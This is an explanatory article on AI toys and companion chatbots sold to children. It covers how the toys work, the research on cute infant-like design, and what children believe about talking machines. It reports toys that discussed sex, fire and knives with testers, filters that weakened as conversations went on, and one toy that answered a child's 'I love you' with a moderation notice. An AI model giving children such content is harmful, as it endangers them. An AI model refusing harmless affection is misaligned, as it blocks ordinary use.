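# Marketing AI assistants to children and the ethics of cute, human-like character design

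## What is sold to children and how it works

Companies sell conversational AI to children as talking plush animals, small robots, characters in apps, and mascots with large eyes and friendly voices. Most of these products run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Developers train this kind of model on very large amounts of text, and it produces a reply to whatever a person says or types. An AI toy is a physical toy that uses such a model, usually over the internet, to hold open-ended conversations. A child can ask it about dinosaurs or a bad day at preschool and get an answer that nobody wrote in advance.

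People readily attribute thoughts, feelings or intentions to things that are not human, as when a driver pleads with a car that won't start or a child worries that a doll is cold. This is called anthropomorphism, and anthropomorphic design is whatever a maker adds to encourage it, such as a face, a voice, a name, or a line like "I missed you." A companion chatbot is a conversational AI whose maker intends it to act as a friend or partner and to sustain that relationship over time. Legal definitions differ, so a plush bear that remembers a child's name and asks about her day may count as a companion chatbot in one place but not another.

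The dispute over these products is about what their friendliness does to children. It may help a child learn. Spichak (2026), in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, cites Dana Suskind, a pediatric surgeon at the University of Chicago, on studies in which children who were anxious about reading found it easier with a social robot. It may also win undeserved trust. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, listed "false trust and friendship" among the harms to young children in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* grants that some of these toys might become valuable learning tools, but warns that an ever-compliant playmate prepares a child poorly for a classroom of real three- and four-year-olds. The same toy could easily have both effects on the same child.

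### Four kinds of product

AI toys reach the youngest children. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four of them for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), an American consumer group. Curio's Grok is a $99 stuffed rocket with a speaker zipped inside, which the company markets for ages 3 to 12. (It is unrelated to the Grok chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.) Miko 3, a $199 robot on wheels with an animated face on a screen, is for ages 5 to 10, and retailers such as Walmart and Target stocked it. FoloToy's Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that ships from China, had no stated age range. The fourth toy, a $97 plastic robot called Robot MINI, also had none, and it could not hold an internet connection long enough to be tested.

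Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reviewed toys for children aged 3 to 12, including Miko 3, Curio's Grem and Bondu, a talking plush dinosaur. The reviewers noticed that age labels can mislead, because some cuddly, colorful toys are labeled 13+ but their advertisements show children between 3 and 8. Another device turns any stuffed animal a child already owns into a talking one. In 2025, Mattel, which makes Barbie, announced a partnership with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

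In companion apps, users pick or invent a character on their phone and exchange messages with it, sometimes for months. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) named Character.AI, Nomi and Replika among the popular ones and advised that nobody under 18 should use them. Nomi's terms set a minimum age of 18, but Michael Robb of Common Sense Media found no effective enforcement. Character.AI long allowed teenagers but closed open-ended chat to users under 18 in November 2025. Robb also presented a nationally representative survey from April and May 2025, in which 72 percent of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion.

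General assistants are the all-purpose chatbots that adults use for work and homework help. OpenAI, Meta and xAI set the minimum age for theirs at 13, and Anthropic at 18, according to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. In 2025, Google began opening its Gemini assistant to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts. Meta also offers teenagers AI "characters" inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, which makes it harder to distinguish an assistant from a companion app.

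Companies often add a mascot to an AI assistant without otherwise changing it. Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant an animated blob called Mico in October 2025, and subscribers to the language app Duolingo can hold AI video calls with Lily, one of its cartoon characters. The mascot changes how the product looks and sounds, but the underlying service's age limit still applies, even where the cartoon would appeal to someone much younger.

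These age limits conflict. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that no one under 13 may use any of its models, yet at least three of the four toys they bought seemed to rely in part on OpenAI's technology. The limit applies to OpenAI's own users, while a toy company is a business customer that builds its own product on OpenAI's models.

### One exchange, step by step

Researchers at the University of Cambridge watched 14 children and their parents play with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio. In one exchange that Spichak describes, a child told the toy it was time to go to sleep, and the toy replied that it did not sleep instead of playing along. The exchange takes a few seconds and may involve several companies. Makers publish little about their own systems, so this section describes how a toy of this kind usually works, and Gabbo may differ in detail.

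The toy first has to pick up the child's voice, and the toy maker decides when it records. Among the toys that Murray and colleagues tested, one recorded only while the child held down a button. Another waited for a wake word and kept recording for ten seconds after the speaker stopped. A third was always on, and surprised the researchers by joining a nearby conversation. Having to hold a button can cut a small child off mid-sentence, while a toy that is always on can mistake a sibling's voice or the television for a question.

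**Speech recognition.** Software, usually on a remote server, turns the sound into text. The toy maker chooses this software and may rent it from a supplier. Common Sense Media found that toys missed speech, switched on when no one had addressed them, and struggled with different speech patterns. Gabbo could not always distinguish the parent from the child. A bare transcript does not show who is speaking, so when a parent and child play with the toy together, their words can reach the next stage as if one person had said them all. Mistakes are also hard to correct later, because a model that works from text receives only the misheard words.

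Before the child's words reach the language model, the toy maker's software adds a block of text, called a system prompt, that the family never sees. It typically gives the character a name and personality, states the age of the audience and lists subjects to avoid. The toy maker writes it and can change it overnight without altering the toy itself. Gaps in these instructions can cause errors, but so can instructions that seem sensible. For example, a rule that the toy must be honest about being a machine could produce the reply that spoiled the bedtime game. An outsider cannot tell whether Gabbo's answer came from such a rule or from the model's training.

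**The language model.** The combined text then goes to a model that the toy maker usually rents from a large AI company and pays for by use. The model breaks the text into small pieces and builds a reply one piece at a time, choosing each from several likely continuations. The choice is partly random, which is why Murray and colleagues got different answers when they repeated a question. The AI company controls the model's training and can change or withdraw the model. The model can state something false or draw on adult material in its training data.

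Parents often cannot find out whose AI model a toy uses. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, with other models available in a menu. Curio named OpenAI and Perplexity AI only in its fine print, in a list of companies that might receive a child's information. There was no model named on Miko 3's packaging or product page.

The AI companies have rules for these customers but do little to vet them at sign-up. OpenAI requires developers to "keep minors safe," and it cut off FoloToy in November 2025 after PIRG published what Kumma had said about sex and fire. PIRG then tried signing up as a developer with five AI companies, as Landymore reports. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, and only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. The testers built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes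 each. Google forbids the use of its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini. FoloToy kept advertising access to an OpenAI model after the ban, while OpenAI said the ban was still in place. R.J. Cross of PIRG concluded that the AI companies were "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties." OpenAI says that its policies bind every developer and that it runs automated checks for harm to minors.

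Those checks are one layer of the guardrails, the instructions and filters that are supposed to stop unsuitable replies. A filter can screen the child's words before they reach the model and the model's reply before it reaches the child. Both the AI company and the toy maker can run filters, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy makers must use the tools that OpenAI offers them. Common Sense Media considers it a weakness that developers train the model on adult material first and add the child-safety layers afterwards.

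Filters can let bad material through. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the filters on two of the seven toys in PIRG's latest tests became less reliable as a conversation went on. Filters can also block something harmless. When a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you," the toy replied, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." This sounds very much like a stock moderation notice triggered by the word "love," although Spichak does not give the cause.

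Text that passes the filters goes to a speech synthesizer, which reads it aloud in a voice the toy maker has picked. This step rarely alters the content, but it hides differences in quality because the same warm voice delivers right and wrong answers. Common Sense Media found factual errors about science and history that sounded authoritative, and a six-year-old has little to check them against.

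Many toys save parts of a conversation, such as a transcript or a few facts about the child, usually on the maker's cloud servers. The software can add these to the hidden instructions for the next conversation, which lets the toy ask about the child's dog by name. If the toy misheard the name, it can repeat the mistake. Some makers also use stored conversations to give parents "insights" into their child's development, which Common Sense Media found were frequently inaccurate. The maker decides what to keep and for how long, and the stored data can leak. *AI Toys Reach Children Before Privacy and Safety Rules Catch Up* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that more than 50,000 Bondu transcripts were leaked.

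### How this differs from earlier talking toys

In the 1960s, Mattel's Chatty Cathy played recorded phrases when a child pulled a string, and in the 1980s the bear Teddy Ruxpin told stories from a tape. The closest predecessor of today's products is Hello Barbie, which Mattel began selling in 2015. When a child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke, the doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to a server, where software analyzed it and picked the most relevant of several thousand lines. The doll could bring up details from a conversation weeks later. Mattel withdrew it after a backlash over hacking and privacy.

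The microphone, the distant server and the memory are all at least a decade old, but the replies now come from a different source. Writers scripted every one of Hello Barbie's lines, so a cautious company could read them all before the doll went on sale. However, the doll had nothing to offer on subjects the writers had not foreseen. A language model can respond to any question, but there is no full list of its replies to check. Companies and outside testers can only try many questions and read the responses, which is why Murray and colleagues describe their results as a sample.

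### How many toys

The most widely circulated sales figure is 22 million AI toys worldwide in 2025. Spichak reported it in June 2026 in a news article for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, including 10 million educational toys in the total, and TechRepublic repeated it two days later. Spichak's article links to SNS Insider's *Smart AI Toy Market Size & Trends*, a sales page for a market-research report. That page gives "over 22 million units" for entertainment alone and lists the 10 million educational units as a separate segment. It also lists over 25 million units for households. Its figures also include coding kits and robots, many of which don't hold conversations, and its list of companies includes Anki, a robot maker that shut down in 2019.

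SNS Insider's estimate of the market's value, $18.52 billion, also fits poorly with the number of units and the price of the toys. Spread over 32 million units (22 plus 10), it comes to almost $580 each, while the toys PIRG bought cost between $97 and $199. Services account for some of the gap, but hardware alone, at 44 percent of the total, still comes to about $256 a unit.

Other firms' estimates for 2025 vary widely. Global Info Research's *Global AI Interactive Toys Market 2026 by Manufacturers, Regions, Type and Application* (2026) gives a higher unit count, 34.36 million, but a much lower market value, $2.8 billion. Market Research Future's *Smart AI Toy Market* gives $42.15 billion, fifteen times as much. For China alone, IT之家's *消息称“AI玩具”赛道火热* (2026) cites industry ministry figures of 29 billion yuan in 2025 and an expected 34.2 billion in 2026. 金融界's *AI玩具赛道成为资本追逐的新风口，市场规模未来有望突破千亿*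 (2026) attributes the same 2025 figure to the Guangdong Toy Association. Twenty-nine billion yuan is roughly $4 billion, more than Global Info Research's estimate for the whole world.

Differences this large suggest that the firms are counting different things, and none of the figures covers only toys that run on a language model. They support little more than a rough estimate of tens of millions of AI toys, loosely defined. Sales do seem to be growing. IT之家 reports that sales of AI toys on the Chinese shopping site Taobao rose by more than 1,600 percent in 2025, though it also describes cooling investment and a problem with returns. Curio itself, in *What Do Kids Actually Prefer?*, calls AI toys "still niche." The highest worldwide unit count is only about one percent of the roughly 3 billion toys and games that Americans alone buy each year.

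## Why large eyes and infant-like features attract people

Most toy companies put their microphones and speakers in a bear, a dinosaur or a small round robot rather than a plain box. The usual explanation for why these designs attract people is the baby schema, a set of infant-like features, such as a large head, a high forehead and big eyes, that people tend to find cute. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed the idea in 1943. He thought these features triggered an inborn urge to look after whatever has them, whether a baby, a doll or an animal.

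Lorenz's own list of infant features is broader than most later summaries. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) translates it from the German as a thick, large head, a domed forehead that dominates the face, large eyes below the middle of the skull, short thick limbs, a rounded body, a soft and elastic surface, and chubby cheeks. Lorenz later added clumsy movement. The list omits a small nose and mouth, which modern definitions nearly always include, although Lorenz drew them that way. It also goes beyond the face to include limbs, body shape, texture and movement, all of which a plush animal can have.

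Lorenz based his idea on observation and took no measurements. Later researchers tested it mostly with faces, which are easier to alter in a controlled way than whole bodies.

### Experiments on faces

In the standard experiment, *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking* (2009), Glocker, Langleben and colleagues made two altered versions of photographs of 17 babies. One version had a rounder face, a higher forehead, larger eyes, and a smaller nose and mouth. The other had the opposite changes. They kept every feature within two standard deviations of the average for real babies so that the faces looked natural. 62 American students rated how cute each face was, from 1 to 5, and 44 other students rated how much they would like to take care of the baby.

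The students found the more babyish versions cuter than the untouched photographs, and the less babyish ones least cute. Their wish to take care of the baby followed the same order, except that men did not distinguish between the most babyish version and the original. Glocker and colleagues gave no standardized effect sizes, but their test statistics allow a rough calculation. For women, the average difference in the wish to care between the most and least babyish versions was about 1.4 times as large as the variation in that difference from person to person. For men, it was about 1.1 times as large. These effects are large, partly because the students knew they would see several versions of each baby and could compare them.

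These participants were adults, with an average age of 19. For toys, it matters more whether small children respond the same way. Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014) tested this with British children aged 3 to 6 in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*. They used the 2009 method to alter photographs of adult and young people, dogs and cats. In one experiment, 50 children saw the two versions of a face side by side for six seconds while a camera tracked their eyes. The children looked longer at the more babyish version. The effect was modest, accounting for about 10 percent of the relevant variation (going by the published test statistic), and it came mainly from the adult faces. For babies, puppies and kittens, looking times did not differ significantly between the two versions.

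In the second experiment, 32 other children rated the cuteness of one picture at a time by pointing to a figure with its hands closer together or further apart. Fifty-eight adults rated the same pictures online. The average ratings, from 1 to 5, were as follows.

| Face | Children, more babyish version | Children, less babyish version | Adults, more babyish version | Adults, less babyish version |
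|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human adult | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Human infant | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Dog | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Puppy | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Cat | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Kitten | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The changed proportions raised the children's ratings by 0.2 points on average, a small effect given that individual ratings typically varied by a point or more. The effect is statistically reliable when children and adults are taken together. The kind of creature mattered far more, with children rating an adult dog about a point above an adult human, whatever its proportions. For a toy designer, choosing an animal over a human character may therefore matter more than the size of its eyes.

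When the children in this experiment saw one picture at a time, they did not look longer at the babyish faces, but they did spend a larger share of their time on the eyes. They looked longer at the babyish version only when two versions appeared together. Borgi and colleagues measured looking and liking, but not whether the children wanted to take care of anything. The evidence on the wish to care comes from adults, who also pay for the toys.

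Kawaguchi and Waller cite several studies in which eye size alone was only weakly related to cuteness, although popular accounts focus mostly on eyes. People seem to respond to the whole arrangement of features. In one of the studies they review, which started from people's ratings instead of a fixed list of features, the cutest babies had a wide forehead, a small chin, chubby features and a big smile. A smile isn't an infant proportion, but it is easy to add to a toy.

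Researchers have not settled whether the response is inborn, as Lorenz thought. Three-year-olds already show it, but they may have learned it from picture books and cartoons. Kawaguchi and Waller cite a study in which babies aged three and a half months and six months looked longer at adult faces than at infant ones. In other studies, the preference for infants over adults first appeared at ages ranging from 7 to the teenage years. The question matters less for design than it might seem, because a learned preference that most three-year-olds share would sell a toy just as well as an inborn one.

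### From faces to products

Car fronts are a particularly good test of whether the effect carries over to objects, because people readily see headlights as eyes. In *Isn’t It Cute*, Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011) had a graphic designer enlarge the headlights of 16 cars by 20 percent, shrink the middle grille by 20 percent, and make the air intake narrower and taller. Twenty-eight students rated the altered cars as cuter than the originals, at 3.75 against 3.49 on a seven-point scale. The difference was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.54), nearly the same as for human faces that the designer had altered in a similar way (d = 0.51). Within the first second, electrodes on the students' cheeks also detected slightly more activity for the altered cars in the muscle that produces a smile.

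However, the difference in smile-muscle activity had disappeared by the second showing, because the response to the ordinary cars had risen to match. Miesler and colleagues correctly emphasize that the response to the babyish cars did not fade, but a company that wants its product to stand out would care about the difference. When the same students judged how attractive the cars were, their muscle activity did not differ between the two types, and they rated the babyish cars no more attractive. So larger headlights made a car seem cuter to people who were thinking about cuteness, but the experiment did not test whether they would rather own it.

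Robots are closer to toys, and the largest set of ratings for them appeared in March 2026. In *The 'Aww' Factor*, Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues (2026) asked 156 adults how cute they found pictures of robots, and 152 others how much they would like to take care of, help or protect the same robots. Across all 251 robots, those rated cuter on average also tended to receive higher average ratings on the second question (r = 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Using separate groups prevented people from making their two answers consistent. However, individual raters agreed poorly about which robots were cute, so we can infer little about any one person's reaction from the averages. The study also did not measure behavior toward a real robot.

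The same data give limited support for making robots cute by copying features from a list. Robots that looked younger seemed cuter (r = −0.64 between cuteness and apparent age), but having a face made only a small difference, and having eyes made no significant difference. A general impression of youth seems to matter more than any single feature.

Perugia and colleagues also review the few experiments that used more than pictures. Feng and colleagues had participants spend a minute with each of five faceless robotic plush toys. A babyish body and a childlike voice led to more caring actions and fewer unsupportive ones, although the effects were smaller for more realistic toys. This is probably the most relevant result for a talking plush animal, because it concerns behavior and the toys had no eyes. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, a cute robot made people more willing to interact for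 entertainment or friendly conversation, but not for financial advice or car repairs. Maeiro and colleagues found that cuteness raised people's initial interest in a robot but not their long-term acceptance of it, which depended on whether they expected it to be useful.

### A bear, a blob and a paperclip

Kumma, FoloToy's talking teddy bear, owes most of its appeal to earlier teddy bears. Perugia and colleagues note that early teddy bears had low foreheads and long muzzles, while later ones have large foreheads and short snouts. Manufacturers moved toward the baby schema over decades, long before any teddy bear contained a language model.

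A modern teddy bear has nearly all the infant-like features that Lorenz listed. Its head is large for its body, and studies of robots have found that a higher head-to-body ratio and a smaller body both make a design look cuter. Its limbs are short and thick. It is also soft, a quality the face experiments could not test, though children in Borgi's study gave "fluffy" as one definition of "cute." Because a stuffed bear can't walk, a child has to carry it, and it flops over when she lets go, so it seems clumsy and in need of care. The speech synthesizer can give it a child's or an adult's voice. The experiment with robotic plush toys suggests that a childlike voice and a babyish body together make people behave more protectively.

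A robot can also come to seem in need of care as people use it. Every Goddamn Day's *Cute robots get used to them* (2016) describes how the company Catalia Health returned to patients' homes to collect robotic weight-loss coaches after a two-month trial. The patients had named the robots and dressed them in hats and scarves, and they did not want to give them up. This is an anecdote about adults, and two months of daily conversation may have mattered more than the robots' looks.

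Microsoft's Mico exists only on a screen, so it cannot be soft to the touch. It is a limbless blob with a face, practically all head, and much of its appeal comes from movement. The Star's *Microsoft hopes Mico succeeds where Clippy failed* (2025) reports that it changes color, spins around, and puts on glasses in "study" mode. Jacob Andreou, a Microsoft vice president, said that users can see its face change when they talk about something sad, and that the aim was an AI companion "that you can really feel." Engadget's *Mico is Microsoft's Clippy for the AI age* quotes the company's description of it as "expressive, customizable and warm." The Star places the design between the faceless symbols that some AI companies use and the flirtatious, human-like avatars that xAI sells.

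The designers' stated reasons have more to do with feeling and responsiveness than with babyishness. A baby's face changes with the mood of a conversation, but so does any attentive adult's. The experiments on proportions can explain why a round blob looks friendlier than a bare text box, but not whatever Mico gains from reacting at the right moment.

Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft's office software, shows that large eyes alone do little to make a character appealing. It had large eyes and a lively manner, but its body was a thin piece of bent wire, with none of the roundness on Lorenz's list. Its behavior caused more trouble than its shape. According to the Journal, it became infamous for persistently offering advice after it first appeared in 1997. Mico, the character in Copilot's voice mode, is much easier to switch off. Microsoft calls it optional, but according to Dataconomy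 it is on by default in that mode. Tapping Mico repeatedly turns it into Clippy, which suggests that Microsoft now regards the old failure with some affection.

### Does a cute design win trust?

It is fairly well established, at least for adults, that infant-like features make people like a character and want to look after it. The evidence that these features also increase trust is mixed. Perugia and colleagues cite two studies in which people rated robots with babyish features as more trustworthy, and one in which the robots seemed more approachable and less intimidating but no more trustworthy. Built In's *Why Are Robots So Freaking Cute?* mentions eldercare research suggesting that people are less receptive to suggestions from cute robots.

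Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers*, showed each of 346 Chinese university students one of two pictures of an AI avatar. The students rated the cuter avatar as warmer, by more than half a standard deviation (d = 0.58), but not as more competent or expert. They also thought it less likely to sacrifice one person to save five, though the picture gave no information about how it would act. In a companion experiment with human faces, 307 students rated a babyfaced person as warmer than a mature-faced one, but the difference in trustworthiness was not statistically significant (d = 0.21, p = 0.062).

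Ratings like these also stop short of what worries critics of AI toys, which is that a child will confide in the toy. None of these experiments measured how much anyone told a cute machine compared with a plain one, and an adult's judgment that a picture looks trustworthy is a poor substitute for a five-year-old's behavior at bedtime. (What children believe about the machine's mind is a separate matter. As Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out, seeing a face in an object does not by itself mean attributing thoughts to it.)

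The idea that infant-like features lead people to buy a product is also mostly an inference. Perugia and colleagues quote online comments on the launch video for Eilik, a baby-like robot, from people who said they needed one or wanted ten. Their enthusiasm is real, but people can comment without buying anything, and those who didn't want the robot had little reason to comment.

### Cuteness as a dark pattern

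In 2019, Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell of Victoria University of Wellington argued that cuteness in home robots can be a dark pattern, meaning a design that steers users into choices that serve the company and go against their own interests. They had laid out much of the reasoning in a 2017 article in The Conversation, *Super cute home robots are coming*. A home robot has cameras, microphones and an internet connection, and many families would hesitate to let one into the house. But the robots Lacey and Caudwell studied, including Jibo and Kuri, looked too weak to worry about. Some had no limbs, some could not speak and some could not move. An owner who has to help a robot like this feels in charge of it, and may come to treat it as a member of the family.

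Lacey and Caudwell extend the argument to privacy, drawing on Luke Stark, a digital media scholar who holds that people guard their data less carefully when they feel warmly toward a device. RNZ (2017) summarizes the result as a "path of least resistance" along which owners exchange personal data for companionship, sometimes without knowing it. Perugia and colleagues add, from the same line of criticism, that people acting on an impulse to interact have little time to think about the terms of service, and that a robot's big eyes often hide its cameras.

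Experiments show that adults want to care for cute robots, but the claim that this makes them disclose information carelessly rests on interpretation of the robots' design, not on a comparison of what people reveal. Lacey went further in Victoria University of Wellington's *Emotional intelligence comes at a cost* (2017), comparing the quick reward from cuteness to gambling or drug taking and describing it as a way around rational thought. Some brain evidence supports the idea of a reward, as Glocker (2009) found that babyish faces activated the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in processing rewards, in women without children. But Kawaguchi and Waller report that two later studies of mothers, by another group, found no difference in neural processing. Even consistent evidence of a reward would not show that people had stopped thinking about their privacy.

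The claim that designers weaken robots on purpose is also open to doubt. Lacey and Caudwell maintain that engineers could build a home robot with all the missing abilities. Even if they could, a company might leave out arms and legs because they are expensive, break, and can pinch a toddler's fingers, so a missing limb is weak evidence of what the company intended. Lacey and Caudwell themselves observe that the appeal of cute products is notoriously short-lived. Cuteness therefore better explains why a family lets a robot into its home than why the family goes on sharing data for years.

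Other writers have since extended the argument. *When it's Cute but also Dark* (Stockman, O'Connell and Nottingham, 2024) suggests that cuteness may work as a dark pattern in the game FarmVille 3, and *Identifying Dark Patterns in Social Robot Behavior* (Dula, Rosero and Phillips, 2025) raises the possibility of dark patterns in robots for elder care and child education. In June 2026, the law professor Ryan Calo warned that home robots would be "dangerously cute." But the underlying problem he named, that "someone else designed and controls" the technology (Tech Policy Lab, *Human vulnerability to 'cuteness' could open door for robots, Co-Director opines*, 2026), also applies to devices that aren't cute.

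Designers reply that children's products are supposed to be cute, and that a cute AI toy is no more sinister than an illustrated alphabet book. The roboticist Brian Scassellati told Every Goddamn Day that his team makes its educational robots attractive as "a very deliberate design choice," because a child first has to decide whether to play with them. A four-year-old who is frightened of a reading tutor won't learn from it. Rounded shapes and a friendly face make a robot more approachable to a child, and the study in which babyish robots seemed less intimidating suggests that adults respond the same way.

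The defense works well for fur, short limbs and a round head, which make a toy pleasant to hold whether or not it records anything. It is weaker as a claim about safety. A child who trusts an ordinary teddy bear because it looks harmless is right, but a connected bear can look exactly the same while its safety depends on a company's servers, filters and data policy, none of which she can see. If an eye has a camera behind it and the family doesn't know, the defense fails, because the appealing feature also conceals the recording.

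Researchers could test part of this disagreement by putting the same software and voice in a plush bear and a plain speaker, letting each child talk to one of them, and comparing what the children disclose. If children told both devices the same things, the remaining objections to cute design would be hidden cameras and impulse buying.

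## What children believe about a machine that talks

Many children place talking machines somewhere between a living creature and an object, and their answers vary with the question. The same child may say that a robot isn't alive but insist that it can see her. She can find a toy bear cute without believing that it knows or feels anything, but she has more reason to wonder what kind of thing it is once it answers her questions.

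In the 1920s, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget began asking children which things were alive or aware. Many of the younger ones said that the sun, the wind or a bicycle was alive or knew what it was doing. Piaget called this animism and thought that children outgrew it in stages. At first they counted anything active as alive, then only things that move, then only things that move by themselves, and by about 11 or 12 only animals and plants. Later psychologists found that much younger children can tell animals from objects if the questions concern familiar things, so Piaget's ages are probably too high. His idea is still influential, and Şahin, writing for the Technical University of Munich, applies it to AI friends.

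Talking machines don't fit rules about movement well, since a smart speaker sits still but answers questions. They also raise the question of what kind of mind a child thinks they have. Freire and colleagues distinguish animism from anthropomorphism, because a person can treat a river as alive without giving it human thoughts. They also separate the ability to plan and act from the ability to feel, so a child may think a toy is clever without thinking it can be hurt.

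### Robots and voice assistants before language models

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known experiment on these questions. Researchers introduced 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 to a humanoid robot called Robovie. Over 15 minutes, the robot shook each child's hand, chatted about coral, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. Then a researcher interrupted the game and ordered Robovie into a closet. Robovie said this was unfair. The researcher answered, "You're just a robot. It doesn't matter to you." Robovie replied that it did matter, and that it was scared of the dark.

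In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that Robovie was intelligent and had feelings. They thought it could be a friend, offer comfort and keep a secret. They thought it deserved fair treatment and that people should not harm it psychologically. But they accepted that people could buy and sell it, and did not think it should vote or earn wages. The 15-year-olds believed in its mind and moral standing less than the younger children did, but more than half still believed in them to some degree. Kahn and colleagues suggested that such robots may come to form their own category, distinct from both people and tools.

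A hidden operator controlled the robot Robovie, whose script included a plea for sympathy. The children had just heard Robovie say it was scared, so their answers show how readily they accept such a claim from a robot. They might have said much less about its feelings if it had gone into the closet quietly.

Voice assistants let researchers study something closer to today's products. In *Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?* (Druga, Breazeal and colleagues, 2017), 26 children aged 3 to 10 tried devices including Amazon's Alexa, Google Home, a small wheeled robot called Cozmo and a tablet chatbot called Julie. The younger children talked to the devices as they would to someone they had just met, asking Alexa its age and favorite color. The older ones wanted to know what a device could do and how it worked ("Do you have a phone inside you?").

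Many of the older children judged a machine's intelligence by what it knew. Violet, who was seven, asked Google Home and Alexa about sloths and ranked Google Home higher because it had an answer. All the older children who rated Alexa thought it was smarter than they were, compared with 20 percent of those who rated Cozmo, though only a handful of children rated each device. Two boys were sure that Cozmo had feelings because it could make its eyes look confused, angry or happy.

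### Young children and a talking red panda

Language models can sustain a conversation that these older devices could not. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) had 23 American children aged 5 and 6 make up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The children told one story with Fluffo, one with a parent and one with both. Afterwards a researcher asked them yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and the parent could do. Each score below is the average number of "yes" answers out of five.

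| Ability | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing, hearing and other senses | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Feeling emotions | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

The children rated their parents higher than Fluffo on everything, so they were not simply confusing it with a person. But they rated it almost as high as their parents on understanding and learning, and they were least sure about its emotions. These scores may be too high, because small children tend to answer yes to yes-or-no questions. Kim and colleagues also did not ask about a plainer machine for comparison. The families were all white, and most of the parents had a university degree.

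A cap of light sensors measured blood flow in the children's brains during the stories, with usable results from 18 children. When they were alone with Fluffo, those who thought it was better able to see and hear showed more activity in a region that people use to think about other minds (r = 0.68). When a parent joined in, the relationship reversed (r = −0.66). Kim and colleagues suggest that a parent can explain what a chatbot is doing, which leaves the child with less to work out. That is plausible, but the session with both the parent and Fluffo always came last, when the children were already used to Fluffo.

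A child's view of a machine changes during play, and interviews cannot show how quickly. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) recorded eight children aged 6 to 11 playing with three of Curio's AI toys. The children asked the toys for their names, birthdays and favorite numbers. A girl called Ivy asked one toy for its phone number and was disappointed that it had none, because she wanted it to be able to talk to the children at any time. One boy tickled a toy's toes and wished it would laugh.

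The children also tested the toys as machines. Joon asked an impossible arithmetic question and cheered when the toy could not answer. Another boy, Logan, thought "it's weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12," since a soft toy was not supposed to be good at math. When a toy went silent in the middle of a story, Nina shook it as if it were asleep and asked, "Are you awake now?" She eventually concluded, "Yeah, this thing does not work." The children belonged to a design group that regularly works with researchers, so they may have been quicker than most to test a toy's limits.

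### A review of 35 studies

The widest collection of evidence on children and modern chatbots is a systematic review by Jayathilake and Ma (2026), *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*. They searched three research databases for English-language studies published between 2022 and August 2025. Each included study had to report original data on people under 18 interacting with a chatbot and name the language model behind it. After screening titles and abstracts, they read 178 articles in full and kept 35. Most of the rejected articles covered the wrong population or had no direct interaction between a child and a chatbot.

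Jayathilake and Ma sorted the features that seemed to encourage anthropomorphism into four groups. In 19 studies the chatbot had a human-like persona, which could be as simple as a gendered voice or the word "I." One chatbot played Noel, a 12-year-old with low vision. In 16 studies the chatbot acted as a supportive companion that joked or offered encouragement. In 14 studies it adjusted its questions and hints to the child, much as a tutor would. In 10 studies it appeared as a non-human character, such as an emu or a friendly tree.

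Jayathilake and Ma explain the effect using a 2007 theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues. People know more about humans than about anything else, so they use that knowledge to interpret unfamiliar things, and a persona encourages this. They do it more when they want company, which a friendly chatbot offers, or when they want to predict what a thing will do. Jayathilake and Ma link tutoring to the wish to predict, because patient help makes the exchange less uncertain for the child.

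They call these features "drivers," which implies that the features cause anthropomorphism, but the evidence can't establish that. They collected features that other researchers had described as prompting a human-like response. Many of the studies were trials of educational tools, and only three of the 35 were purely quantitative. To find out whether a backstory or a joke causes anthropomorphism, researchers would have to remove it and see what changes.

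Jayathilake and Ma grouped the results by age using Piaget's stages of development, roughly ages 2 to 7, 7 to 11, and 12 and over.

| What children did | Studies | Ages |
|---|---|---|
| Treated the chatbot as a friend, parent, teacher or playmate | 20 | All ages, but as a romantic partner only from 12 |
| Explained its failures in human terms, such as being tired | 12 | All ages, but abandoned it in frustration only at 7 to 11 |
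| Treated it politely, felt less clever than it, or abused it | 12 | All ages, but deliberate abuse only from 12 |
| Asked it personal questions or confided in it | 10 | Questions at all ages, confiding from 7 |
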